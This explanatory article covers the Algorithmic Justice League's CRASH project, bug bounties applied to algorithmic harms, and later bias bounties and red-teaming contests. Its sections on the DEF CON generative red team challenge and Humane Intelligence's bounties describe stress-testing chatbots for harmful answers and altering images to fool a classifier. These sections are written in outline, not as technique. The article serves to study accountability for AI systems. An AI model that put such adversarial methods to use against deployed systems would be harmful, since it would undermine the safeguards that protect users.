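# Community reporting of algorithmic harms and the Algorithmic Justice League's CRASH project

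## The CRASH project and its 2022 report on bug bounties

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), a US advocacy and research group, started the Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH) project in 2020 to find ways for people harmed by automated systems to report the harm and have it put right. The project's main publication, *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* by Kenway, François and colleagues, appeared in January 2022. In a bug bounty programme, an organisation pays outsiders who report security flaws in its products. The report examines how much of that practice would carry over to harms that may have nothing to do with hacking.

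### Algorithmic harm and the difficulty of reporting it

An algorithmic harm is an injury, loss or unfair treatment that a person or group suffers from the use of an automated system. On its CRASH page, the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) describes a teacher who loses a job after an automated assessment tool returns a low rating, and a Black man who is at home when police arrest him because software wrongly matched his face to security camera footage. AJL asks how these people could report what happened, how they would know that the algorithm was at fault, and how they could prove it.

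The teacher sees a dismissal and perhaps a score, but not how the tool arrived at it. The Rockefeller Foundation, which funded CRASH, noted in its description of the project that many people do not realise an algorithm played any part in a decision about them. Bias is even harder to prove, because it is a pattern across many people and each of them has only one case. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes how the city of Rotterdam used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud. The predictions led to investigations of young single mothers with limited Dutch in particular, and the city wrongly lowered some people's benefits. A woman in that position would know she was under investigation, but to show that the model treated women like her differently, she would need everyone else's records, which the city held.

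It is also unclear whom she should tell. According to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), much of what was then known about AI harms came from academic researchers and investigative journalists, who had limited access to the systems and often met hostility from the developers.

### Where CRASH came from

AJL's own reputation rests on that kind of outside research. Its founder, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, began the Gender Shades project in 2016 as her master's thesis at MIT, after face detection software had trouble with her own face. She followed it with a widely known paper with Timnit Gebru in 2018, according to AJL. Buolamwini's work showed that some facial analysis software misclassified Black women 35% of the time and white men 1%. By June 2020, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had all said they would stop or pause their facial recognition products for law enforcement.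 CRASH was an attempt to give people without a laboratory a way to bring about change comparable to a skilled researcher's.

The project grew out of a meeting between Buolamwini and Camille François, a researcher on technology and human rights, at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy. François told the foundation that the idea of applying information security models such as bug bounties to algorithmic harms "emerged naturally" as the two compared their work in the library. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a designer and scholar, joined them as the third co-lead. The project was first called the Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty Project. The foundation's grant record uses that name and describes a participatory platform where individuals and companies could identify, voice and address harms.

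The project's later name refers to community reporting instead of bounties, and its stated aims are also broader. The team planned to examine bounties, audits, education and coordinated disclosure as ways to prevent harms. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the responsible organisation first and publishes it later on agreed terms. The team also planned to explore reporting systems and research methods that would help people report harms. The last aim was redress, which means putting a harm right for the person who suffered it, for example by reversing a decision or paying compensation. AJL proposed to prototype ways of routing each report to someone able to act on it, whether a journalist, a lawyer, a community organiser or a technologist.

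### How a security bug bounty works

Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, launched the first bug bounty in 1995, according to ZDNet's *The new weapon in the fight against biased algorithms*. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* reports that the standard prize stayed at about $500 until 2010, when Google and others began to outbid one another. In 2016 the US Department of Defense opened Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bounty, to more than 1,400 hackers. One found a flaw within 13 minutes. The programme ended with 138 reports and $75,000 in payments.

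Lisa Wiswell Coe, who managed Hack the Pentagon, explained in Decipher's *'Drive It Like You Stole It'* that a bounty also legally authorises people to do something that would otherwise be a felony. Researchers call such protection a safe harbour, meaning a promise or rule that shields good-faith testers from legal action or loss of access.

For *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel (2025) interviewed 13 people who run bug bounties for their employers, and their account covers the whole process. The organisation first sets the scope (the kinds of flaw it will accept) and a scale of rewards, and decides whether to open the bounty to anyone or only to researchers it invites. A researcher then tests the product and submits a report, ideally with steps that let others reproduce the flaw.

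The next step is triage, the sorting of incoming reports by validity, severity and who should act on them. Many reports are what managers call noise, because they are out of scope, duplicate earlier reports, or are the raw output of automated scanners. Triagers assess the severity of the rest, often with a standard numerical score, and severity largely determines the payment. The manager then has to find the team in the company responsible for the faulty product and get it to fix the problem. The last step, disclosure, is usually a negotiation. Researchers want to publish because their careers depend on reputation, while companies want time to issue a patch and let customers install it. Ninety days is a common wait before publication.

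Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd act as intermediaries between organisations and researchers, with the organisation as their client. They advise the organisation on programme design, find researchers in their databases, check identities and handle payments across currencies and tax systems. For a further fee, they also triage reports.

### The report's method and its design levers

Josh Kenway, François, Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini wrote the report. AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022) describes their method. They interviewed bounty experts and practitioners, reviewed the literature, analysed past and present approaches to disclosing vulnerabilities, and wrote a case study of Twitter's 2021 contest for finding bias in its image-cropping tool. The interviewees included HackerOne's chief executive and chief technology officer, and the security researchers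 who ran Hack the Pentagon. The report's account of how bounties work in security is therefore well supported, but its conclusions about algorithmic harms rest mostly on analogy because there were only a handful of cases to study.

The authors used this material to derive a set of "design levers", the choices that distinguish one programme from another. Kucenko and colleagues reproduce the full scheme.

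| Lever | Options |
|---|---|
| Target entities | Voluntary (reports only about organisations that have agreed to receive them) or adversarial (reports about other organisations too) |
| Compensation | Non-monetary benefits; a bounty for each new finding; a temporary contract, paid whatever the findings; salaried employment |
| Disclosure | Delayed full disclosure; coordinated disclosure; non-disclosure |
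| Participation | Public, or private and by invitation |
| Management | By a platform, by the organisation itself, or a mixture |
| Duration | Ongoing or time-limited |
| Scope and access | Scope from constrained to expansive; access from "closed box" (public resources only) to "open box" (extra technical or organisational access) |

Delayed full disclosure lets a researcher publish after a fixed time without the organisation's approval, which makes it much stronger than coordinated disclosure on agreed terms.

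The scheme is useful because it separates design choices that people tend to bundle together. A company inviting hackers to test its own product for cash, which is how people tend to picture a bounty, is only one of many combinations of the levers. For somebody with a harm to report, the first lever may well determine whether they can report it at all. If a programme is voluntary and the company behind the rating tool has never joined one, the teacher has nowhere to send the report, however generous the rewards are elsewhere.

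### Five findings

Kenway and colleagues reported five findings, each with a recommendation. The first was that companies had begun to extend bounties beyond security. Google and Facebook were paying for reports of data abuse, and Rockstar Games for reports of systematic errors in the software that flags cheating players. No best practice had emerged, but the researchers expected the trend to accelerate and advised organisations to prepare by using the levers to design programmes deliberately.

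The acceleration has not happened for bias bounties, at least. The market research firm Forrester also predicted that many major companies would offer them in 2022. But in a search that ran to November 2024, Kucenko and colleagues found that Twitter was still the only company to have held one for its own AI tool, though other organizations, such as the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, have run contests. Ordinary security channels have not filled the gap. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% addressed AI risks explicitly. Flaws framed as breaches of ordinary security goals were in scope 91% of the time, harmful output 45% and hallucination 17%. Most of the public incidents they compared with these policies concerned harmful content, so vendors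 are most open to reports of problems that account for a minority of these incidents.

The second finding, on an organisation's capacity to act on reports, and the fifth, on secrecy and the protection of outside research, are the most important in the report and are discussed more fully below. The third concerns community. Bounty platforms not only pass on reports but also publish teaching materials and tools, and their members develop and share their own. Research on algorithmic harms had nothing equivalent. Raji told ZDNet that audits were coming from separate disciplines, and that one goal of the project was to give people resources to take part on more equal terms. The report recommends building such resources, but warns against communities that exclude people from outside computer science, including community advocates, and treat technical skill as the only kind that counts. The fourth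 finding, on who does the work and for what pay, connects the report to the labour critique of bounties.

### The capacity to act on a report

Kenway and colleagues argue that bounties play only a small part in security, which is easy to miss because of their appeal. A mature company works on security throughout the life of a product, and a bounty is one part of that work. They recommend applying the same lifecycle approach to algorithmic harms. To respond to reports of these harms, they write, organisations need "digestive systems" to prioritise, assess and act on them.

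Security practitioners had been making this argument about their own field for years. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bounty programme and advised on Hack the Pentagon, told the Pentagon not to begin with cash rewards. She told Popular Science that an organisation should first be able to trace a flaw to its root, patch it and test the patch. Microsoft had no shortage of reports before it started paying for bugs, since its security address was receiving at least 250,000 emails a year.

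The interviews by Plantin and Hurel show that much can go wrong even when a company runs a bounty and has a severity scale and deadlines. One manager reported that an internal document was open to staff who should not have seen it, and a colleague replied that this did not matter because "people don't have the link". Another manager described engineers who insist that a bug is somebody else's responsibility. A third fought the developers to get a 90-day limit for repairs, and some repairs still took longer.

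A report of algorithmic harm would be harder to resolve. With the dismissed teacher, the fault might lie in the data, the model, the way the school used the score, or all of these, and the vendor and the school would each have reason to blame the other. The problem may have no internal owner. If nobody has the authority to change the system or reverse the decision, a new reporting channel mainly produces sorted complaints, and the people who wrote them have recounted a bad experience for nothing.

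One problem with this argument is that a company that must build its capacity first can put off listening to reports indefinitely. Reports can also create pressure to build that capacity. One manager in Plantin and Hurel's study takes old, unrepaired bugs to the board for this purpose. Moussouris's advice was about cash rewards, so a company could follow it and still open an unpaid channel, staffed by a competent person, while it builds the rest. That also seems the more sensible reading of the AJL finding.

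### Platforms and secrecy

The fifth finding concerns intermediary platforms. A few dominate the business, and they typically give the target organisation a right of non-disclosure. Kenway and colleagues argue that the platforms' business models and funding tend to make them favour those organisations, for example when deciding whether a report may become public. This can happen without bad faith, because the target organisation pays the platform and can take its business elsewhere, whereas any one researcher is easy to replace.

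Security practice is less one-sided than this might suggest. Plantin and Hurel found that researchers often begin by threatening to publish within 90 days, and that managers usually respond by negotiating, sometimes asking for a say in the researcher's blog post. Researchers in public programmes keep some freedom to publish, while those in private programmes have most likely signed a non-disclosure agreement. The study also found that clients were content for platforms to stay in the background, though all 13 interviewees worked on the side that pays the bounties.

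The arrangement is much harder to justify for algorithmic harms, where secrecy still serves the company's commercial interests but brings the public little benefit. Delay makes sense in security because an attacker who reads about an unpatched flaw can use it against the customers the report was supposed to protect. Publishing that a rating tool marks down certain teachers usually gives an attacker little to use, while keeping it secret leaves other teachers rated by the same tool unaware that they have grounds for complaint.

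The report recommends fostering and protecting participatory, adversarial research and guaranteeing some form of public disclosure. "Adversarial" here means that the target has not consented. This matters because the companies with most to hide are the least likely to consent. When Raji audited Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition, and found gender and racial bias, Amazon's response was "incredibly hostile and defensive", she told ZDNet. A programme that depended on Amazon's agreement would probably not have covered that study.

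### Bounties as piecework

*Bounty Everything* (2022), by Ellis and Stevens, examines the same industry from the testers' perspective. It draws on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts, according to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies at Columbia University, which hosted a joint launch of the two reports. Ellis and Stevens describe bounty hunting as piecework. Researchers are paid per bug, on terms that vary greatly between companies, and lack the job security and access of regular security staff. Public figures support their account of the pay. Apple has advertised rewards of up to $1 million, but Popular Science reported that most bounties were closer to $200 than to $2,000 and that much of the work went to young people in countries where a dollar buys more.

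Kenway and colleagues agree with much of this. In their fourth finding, they describe many bounty schemes as outsourcing, with compensation that is absent, uncertain or incomplete. They call for serious effort to recruit and keep a diverse community of researchers and advocates, and to pay them fairly. Their levers include contracts and salaries, which are a partial remedy because they pay people whether or not they find anything.

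Ellis and Stevens also raise a problem that better pay would not solve. If companies can rely on a cheap pool of outsiders to catch mistakes, they have less reason to avoid making them, and the model can end up supporting a business of "rapid iteration and perpetual beta". In security, perpetual beta means releasing software with vulnerabilities. When a system scores teachers or matches faces for the police, it means testing the system on the people it is used on, most of whom never agreed to take part. This is a more serious objection to algorithmic harm bounties than low pay, and the AJL report addresses it only indirectly, through its demand that bounties be part of a full lifecycle of prevention.

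### Where the analogy breaks down

Some algorithmic harms look like bugs. A face matcher that fails more often on dark skin has a measurable defect that its makers presumably did not intend, and an outsider can demonstrate it with a set of test images. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that bounties offer a legal and attractive way to report a problem directly to the organisation responsible, which is reasonable for defects like this. It also cautions that bug bounties do not solve every problem and that going to the public is sometimes appropriate.

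Other harms occur when a system works as its designers intended. Costanza-Chock, who is transgender and nonbinary, has described going through airport body scanners in the United States. The officer has to press a blue "boy" button or a pink "girl" button before the scan, and the machine then often flags Costanza-Chock's body for a more invasive search. The harm comes from the two-button design, which no patch will fix unless somebody decides that the design is wrong.

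The tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, whom Buolamwini supported, opposed their landlord's plan to replace key fobs with facial recognition. They pointed to the technology's errors on people of colour, but they also did not want the building to track them or their guests, and a more accurate system would have tracked them better. The landlord eventually shelved the plan. It is hard to see how a bounty could have produced that result, because a bounty takes the product's existence for granted. Participants in the workshop behind *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), a study of queer perspectives on bias bounties, also said that bounties offer little room to question whether a system is legitimate.

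In the ZDNet interview, given while the research was under way, Raji described further differences. Security researchers have had decades to agree on what counts as a flaw and how to rank flaws. No such agreement exists for algorithmic harm, and the person harmed may judge it quite differently from the company. The remedy can be far more expensive than a patch, up to redesigning the product or taking it off the market. The people affected by bias are often not the paying customers, so the company loses little by ignoring them. Raji concluded that cooperation would come only "through regulation or extreme public pressure". François was more hopeful about voluntary efforts. Asked about companies' fear of a backlash, François told McGirt and Vanian (2022), in *A strategy to minimize bias in A.I. that any company can use*, "Twitter did it, Twitter's fine". But Twitter had already decommissioned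 the tool it offered for testing, and the scarcity of later company programmes favours Raji's view.

Bug bounties are least suited to algorithmic harms when it comes to redress. A bounty pays the person who finds a flaw, who need not have been harmed by it, and the repair protects future users, but neither gives the teacher back a job. Bounties also generally pay nothing for a flaw that somebody has already reported, and triagers set the second report aside as noise. But with algorithmic harms, the second report comes from a second person who needs a remedy, and a hundred similar reports may be the best available evidence that the system is at fault.

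### What CRASH has produced

The 2022 report and the talks presenting it to security specialists are the project's main known results. François and Costanza-Chock presented the report in February 2022 at a conference of USENIX, a computing association. Their title, *Neither Band-Aids nor Silver Bullets*, fairly summarizes their position. In April, François discussed the report with HackerOne co-founder Alex Rice and Intel's Amit Elazari at a Stanford Cyber Policy Center seminar announced as *Bug Bounties & Bridge-Building* (2022). AJL's research list also includes "Who Audits the Auditors?", a study of algorithm auditing. The group collects accounts of harm through a form on its website.

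On its project page, the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) still writes that CRASH "will prototype" reporting and redress systems, and it lists no finished product. AJL has announced neither the participatory platform that Rockefeller's grant was meant to fund nor a working system for routing reports to lawyers, journalists and organisers.

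## Bias bounties in practice, from Twitter to Humane Intelligence

In the summer of 2021, while the Algorithmic Justice League was still working on its report, Twitter held the first known bias bounty, a contest or programme that rewards outsiders for finding, measuring or correcting unfair behaviour in an AI system. Several more have followed, many of them connected to Rumman Chowdhury, the data scientist who led the Twitter team. These bounties are a better test of the approach than the analogy with security, although most asked entrants for something other than a report of harm.

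### Twitter's image-cropping challenge

From January 2018, Twitter cropped the pictures in its previews with a saliency model, software trained on records of eye movements to predict which part of an image people look at first. In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, tweeted that the crop favoured his white face over a Black colleague's, and other users began running their own tests. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) reports that Twitter's machine learning ethics team, META, tested the model for four months and found that it favoured women over men and white people over Black people. In May 2021 Twitter published the results and stopped cropping ordinary photos in its mobile timeline.

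Chowdhury had first thought of a bias contest three years earlier at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, and the team had about four weeks to organise one for the 2021 convention. The challenge ran from 30 July to 6 August, and Twitter (2021) announced that anyone with a HackerOne account could take part. Twitter released the model and the cropping code for the challenge. It had already made both public in May, which helped calm worries inside the company about trade secrets.

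Entrants had to submit a written account of a harm, their own score for it, and a link to code and data that would let the judges reproduce it. Kucenko and colleagues set out the scoring rules, which gave more points to harms from ordinary pictures than to harms from doctored ones, and more to stereotyping or under-representation than to economic or psychological harm. The judges then multiplied the points by factors that included severity, the number of users affected, and the quality of the evidence. One of the four judges was Twitter's head of security.

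About 30 entries arrived, most in the last few hours, and the staff had less than 48 hours to grade them. The first prize of $3,500, half of the $7,000 fund, went to Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland. According to HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*, Kulynych looked for changes to computer-generated faces that would raise their saliency scores. BBC's *Twitter algorithm prefers slimmer, younger, light-skinned faces* lists the changes that worked: lighter or warmer and smoother skin, and often a younger, slimmer and more stereotypically feminine appearance. The start-up Halt AI took second prize for showing that the algorithm cropped elderly and disabled people out of pictures. Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher, came third with evidence that it cut Arabic text out of memes more often than English.

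Most of these findings concerned groups that Twitter's own study had not covered. Kyra Yee, an engineer on the team, admitted to Tech Brew that the study had reduced race to Black and white. The contest therefore succeeded in widening the search for bias, but it is harder to credit it with changing the product. Twitter had begun to withdraw the crop three months earlier, and the published accounts describe no further change that came from an entry.

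Twitter announced the contest as a "one-off challenge", though Chowdhury hoped to make it a permanent programme. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off the META team. One former member wrote that all but one person on the team had lost their jobs, Gizmodo (2022) reported. Twitter has held no public bias bounty since.

### Disputes over the scoring

AJL praised the contest for rewarding entrants who explained why a bias would hurt a community. But Costanza-Chock objected to the extra points for harms that affected more people. Trans people are a small share of users, so researchers seeking points would have a reason to study harms to larger groups, even when the harm to trans people was worse. In its report, AJL also criticized Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores and for giving nothing to the users who first raised the problem.

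The contest rules required "a substantial novel contribution" beyond Twitter's own paper. If Madland had waited a year and entered the contest with the same observation, he could not have won a prize, because Twitter had by then confirmed it.

Critics also disagreed about how open Twitter had been. Kucenko and colleagues class the access as "open box", since entrants had the model and code. Lopez, in a conference article that they summarise, points out that entrants could submit pictures and get back heat maps, scores and crops, but learned little about why the model behaved as it did. Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible algorithms, called the cropping tool unimportant compared with the systems that rank tweets and target advertisements, which stayed closed.

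On scoring, Yee made the same point as Raji, that people disagree about what counts as a harm. When several entries that the staff admired scored too low for a prize, the organisers created "honorable mentions" on the spot. That was a decent solution for one weekend, but it suggests that the scoring rules missed some of what the organisers thought important.

### From Twitter to DEF CON

Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit whose founders had organised Twitter's contest, ran the next one. In autumn 2022 it offered $16,000 for models that could label computer-generated faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age. Entrants had to build a tool rather than examine an existing product. Kucenko and colleagues found no announcement of the winners and could no longer open the organisation's website.

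Chowdhury went on to lead Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public testing of AI systems. In August 2023 it ran the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON with the nonprofit SeedAI and AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists. Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models tested came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, and the winners received a graphics card, as *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reported.

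The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations, almost eight per person. SeedAI had flown in 220 students from 18 states, so the crowd was somewhat broader than the convention's usual one. Participants didn't need to code to chat with a model, which makes this the easiest of the large events for a layperson to join. But the organisers wrote the tasks, and a participant who had already suffered harm from a chatbot elsewhere had nowhere to report it.

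The 2024 event was closer to a reporting channel. Participants documented flaws in a single model, using an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the event as "less flashy and more procedural" than the first. However, this format was better suited to people who already knew how to evaluate a model.

### Humane Intelligence's bounties

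In 2024 Humane Intelligence announced that it would run ten bias bounties over the coming year, with support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The first opened in May with a $10,000 prize fund and used data from the 2023 DEF CON event. At the advanced level, entrants built a model to estimate the probability that a prompt would draw a false, biased or misleading answer from a chatbot. At the intermediate level, they generated artificial data to fill gaps in the dataset. Beginners looked for the gaps, proposed new categories of data and, for each category, wrote five prompts that would produce harmful answers.

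Humane Intelligence's *Bias Bounty* page refers to its "first ten challenges" but lists only four sets of challenges, the last of which closed in November 2025. The total is ten if each skill level in the first three sets and each track in the fourth counts as a challenge. By that count, the nonprofit met its target of "10 programs" about half a year late, and the programs covered far fewer separate subjects than that phrase suggests.

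The fourth set, in autumn 2025, covered neurodivergent people's use of conferencing platforms such as Zoom and the role of emotion-detecting AI on those platforms. Humane Intelligence ran it with CoNA Lab and the company Valence AI. Entrants could choose a machine learning track or a design track. The design track asked them to identify barriers and propose improvements, so people who struggle with video meetings could draw on that experience without building a model. Zoom was not a partner, so the people best able to fix its product had not committed to reading the results.

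| Contest | Who could enter | What entrants submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Anyone with a HackerOne account | An account of a harm, with code to reproduce it |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | No stated limits | A model that labels faces |
| DEF CON, 2023 | People at the convention, including invited students | Conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Members of the public in the United States | Biased answers from a chatbot |
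| Humane Intelligence 1, 2024 | No stated limits | Prompts, artificial data or a prediction model |
| Humane Intelligence 2 (extremist images), 2024 | Adults who signed a data waiver | An image classifier; at the advanced level, also altered images to fool it |
| Humane Intelligence 3 (tree planting in India), 2024–25 | No stated limits | An essay, an analysis of a dataset or a model recommending sites |
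| Humane Intelligence 4 (accessibility), 2025 | Individuals and teams worldwide | Design proposals or machine learning work |

The published results of these contests mention no changes to deployed systems, and several of the contests did not involve a deployed system. In the extremist-image contest, for example, entrants had to build a detector from a dataset. Such an entry may well be useful to the partner organisation later, but it is a contribution to research and development, and nobody has to respond to it as they would to a complaint.

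Chowdhury stepped down as head of the nonprofit in 2025 and formed a separate public benefit corporation, also called Humane Intelligence. Mala Kumar became interim executive director of the nonprofit, which is raising money for future bounties, according to Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones*. In December 2025 Kumar announced that the programme would move to Zindi, a data science platform with users in more than 185 countries. The Heising-Simons Foundation is paying for the move, and the nonprofit Radiant Earth is a partner.

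It is unclear whether any bounty ran in 2026. Humane Intelligence's list of past challenges ends with the accessibility set, and the two described as in preparation have opening and closing dates marked "TBD". The first is on FarmerChat, an AI assistant for smallholder farmers from the organisation Digital Green, and is meant to draw on the knowledge of women farmers. The second, with Tattle Civic Tech, deals with intimate images and gender-based violence. The FarmerChat bounty would be the first of the nonprofit's own contests to focus on a named assistant that its partner provides, so findings would at least reach people who could act on them.

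Humane Intelligence expects Zindi to lower costs, standardise the scoring and bring in people without advanced degrees. The first two aims may make the third harder to achieve. A platform can automatically score a classifier against hidden answers, but a person has to read a farmer's account of bad advice, which costs more.

### How an automatic bounty works

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes fully automatic scoring, with no need for a human judge. An entrant submits a rule that picks out a group of people or cases, along with a replacement model meant to make fewer errors on that group. The organiser checks both on data that entrants have not seen. If the entry passes, the system uses the replacement for that group and keeps the old model for everyone else.

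The test for acceptance is a single product. Write μ for the group's share of the population, Δ for the fall in its error rate and ε for the threshold. The organiser accepts the entry if

μ × Δ ≥ ε.

Suppose a group makes up 4% of the population and the model gives the wrong result for 30% of its members. An entrant's replacement model gives the wrong result for 10% of them. The group's error rate falls by 20 percentage points. Results for everyone else stay the same, so the overall error rate falls by 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 points. If the threshold is 0.5 points, the entry passes.

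The same arithmetic limits how long the contest can go on. Each accepted entry removes at least 0.5 percentage points of overall error, and error cannot fall below zero, so the organiser can accept at most 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 entries, or 40 if the model starts with an overall error of 20%. If the organiser pays in proportion to the improvement, the maximum total payout is also known in advance.

These limits assume that the organiser knows the true error rates. In practice the organiser has only a sample, so the version of the method for that case accepts entries at three quarters of the threshold, here 0.375 points. With high probability, every accepted entry then brings a real improvement of at least 0.25 points, and the maximum number of acceptances rises to 400. Under the paper's formula, this guarantee requires roughly 5.5 billion labelled examples for 1,000 submissions, 95% confidence and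 a threshold of 0.5 points. That is a worst-case figure, and an organiser could try using fewer examples, but would lose the guarantee that makes the scheme attractive.

An entry also cannot lower overall error by more than the group's share of the population, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. With a threshold of 0.5 points, an entry for a group that makes up 0.4% of the population cannot qualify, even if the model is wrong about every member and the replacement is always right. Costanza-Chock's objection to Twitter's scoring applies more strongly here, because Twitter's judges could make an exception.

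Later entries can also undo earlier repairs where groups overlap. To limit this, Globus-Harris and colleagues check after each update whether an older version of the model did better on a group already on the list, and if so, restore that version for the group. The protection is approximate, since a group's error can still rise by up to ε divided by the group's share. For the 4% group, that is 12.5 percentage points, so its error could go from 10% back up to 22.5% without breaking the guarantee. In the paper's experiments on US census data, the test errors of accepted groups did not rise, so the tolerance may matter less in practice than in theory.

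The researchers tried a simplified version with 83 students in an undergraduate class. Teams that combined automated searches with their own ideas about which groups to examine did better than teams that relied on automation alone, which is some evidence that involving people helps. One of the most successful teams had 15 updates accepted and reduced overall error from 28.0% to 16.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from the first two updates, which trained separate models for men and women. The other 13, for groups such as office clerks and estate agents, reduced error by a total of 0.3 percentage points.

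### Harms the method cannot represent

Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main limitation is that it measures error only on the data the organiser has. If those data contain few members of a group, or only unusual ones, the model may look accurate for the group when it is not. If the organiser never collected the information that would predict well for the group, no entrant can submit a better model. A persistently high error rate would at least show where to collect more data.

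The method also misses harms that are not errors, because it needs a correct answer for each case. There is no correct crop of a photograph, for example, and the method would not cover the Brooklyn tenants' objection to being tracked. The answers treated as correct can also be biased. If a city's records of welfare fraud reflect which people its inspectors chose to investigate, a model that reproduces the inspectors' habits will score well.

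Entrants also bear the burden of supplying a working model. The researchers defend this requirement. Without a rule defining the group, an entrant could submit a handful of cherry-picked failures, and without a better model, nobody could tell a neglected group from a case like blurry photographs, where improvement may be impossible. They suggest an interface in which a person collects examples of bad results and software then tries to build the rule and the model. That would help people who have many examples, but not someone who has only their own case.

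### Objections from the people affected

*Bound by the Bounty* asked queer people what they wanted from such contests. At a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, nine teams of about three to five people criticised and redesigned bias bounties. Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, who had both helped to run Twitter's challenge, co-wrote the paper. Some of their co-authors had taken part in that challenge and been disappointed by how it scored queer harms.

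Six of the nine teams raised the risks of taking part. Reporting a harm that a person suffered for being queer can reveal that the person is queer, which could be dangerous for a teenager living with hostile parents. Searching for harmful output also means reading a lot of it. The teams asked for anonymous reports, warnings and extra safeguards for young people. A public contest whose organizers ask for reproducible evidence and present the winners on stage does not fit these needs well.

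Two teams questioned who should own a bounty. One proposed that local youth centres look after the data, with technology companies supplying "tooling, not governance". Participants also wanted communities to have the power to veto a system. They saw some value in bounties as a way to open the search for bias to more people, but the authors conclude that bounties cannot be effective unless communities own them. That seems too strong, because a company-owned contest uncovered biases at Twitter. The claim is more convincing when applied to what happens after a contest, because Twitter's owner could end the whole effort in an evening.

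Three teams said that bounties favour technical people. All the participants were attending an academic computing conference, so the barrier is presumably higher for most others. The survey by Kucenko and colleagues supports this, finding that most contest winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. Even in the Department of Defense's contest, which required no coding, first prize went to a security professional, who showed among other things that the chatbot discriminated against pregnant women. The two studies are not fully independent, since Nathan Dennler is an author of both. The survey looked at winners because organisers publish little about other entrants, so we can't tell from it whether affected people stayed away or entered and lost.

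Humane Intelligence has responded through the design of its challenges. It offers beginner levels, video tutorials and a chat server where people can find teammates, and it says it designs its challenges with the people most affected. Kucenko and colleagues see the separate levels as a step in the right direction. But the beginner level of the first bounty graded prompts by how many violations they produced and how varied they were, which favours systematic testers over people with one bad experience to describe. For the extremist-image contest, the organisers dropped the beginner level because of the sensitive subject. That was probably wise, but it excluded people targeted by such propaganda who cannot train an image classifier.

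Kucenko and colleagues also warn that making bounties easier for companies can make them worse for entrants. A company that fears receiving many poor reports may require technical credentials, and one that fears bad publicity may require entrants to keep quiet. The fear of bad publicity has some basis, since NBC News covered Twitter's contest under the headline "Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamophobic". Kucenko and colleagues recommend that organisers design bounties jointly with users from under-represented groups, though they concede that companies may see this as another burden.

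## Harm reports collected by advocacy groups

A harm report is an account, by the person affected or a witness, of a harm they attribute to an automated system. A person can send one to an advocacy group after a single bad experience, without submitting any code. The company or agency behind the system does not have to agree to receive the report and has no duty to respond, and the outcome depends largely on the group that collects it.

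### Two open forms

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) has an online form, the *Harm Report*, for people who believe AI has harmed them. In the form's introduction, AJL promises a reply within 48 hours on weekdays and 72 hours at weekends. It suggests that anyone who needs legal advice or a lawyer contact their state's office of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation. People can also ask AJL to send them a copy of their data or delete it.

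The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) collects the accounts to hold companies accountable, help build better systems and strengthen its advocacy. Its *Share Your Story. Spark Change* page links the form to guides on eight areas, including housing, employment and healthcare, which may help people work out whether an algorithm played a part in what happened to them. AJL does not publish on either page how many reports it has received or what came of them, so people deciding whether to fill in the form cannot tell how earlier reporters fared.

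AlgorithmWatch opened a similar form in Germany on 19 May 2025. In its press release, *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025), the group said it would investigate the reports and confront politicians and the systems' providers with the evidence.

The form requires very little proof. The sample message in AlgorithmWatch's *Report algorithmic discrimination!* is from someone whose insurer quoted a higher price than an acquaintance pays, and who only suspects that pricing software is the reason. AlgorithmWatch sees it as its own job to find out whether this is happening on a large scale. It warns that software may disadvantage a group nobody would think of, such as female dog owners over 40 in one postal district, so it advises people to think about exactly what information they entered. They can attach letters, screenshots or a recording, and they can report anonymously, as participants in the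 queer workshop on bias bounties had wanted.

AlgorithmWatch gives no legal advice and refers people to equality bodies in Germany and the EU. It acknowledges that this route is limited because Germany's General Equal Treatment Act covers only six grounds, such as ethnic origin and disability, and protection against discrimination by state authorities is weak. That weak protection would affect a welfare claimant in the position of the Rotterdam women.

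AlgorithmWatch does not appear to have published any results from the form in the year and a half since it opened. Like AJL's form, it accepts reports about any system, so a hundred reports may concern a hundred systems and reveal little about any of them. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that a collector should combine reports about one system over time to find patterns it can act on. They know of no such mechanism for AI in mainstream use. AJL's campaign on airport face scans came fairly close to one.

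### "Comply to Fly?"

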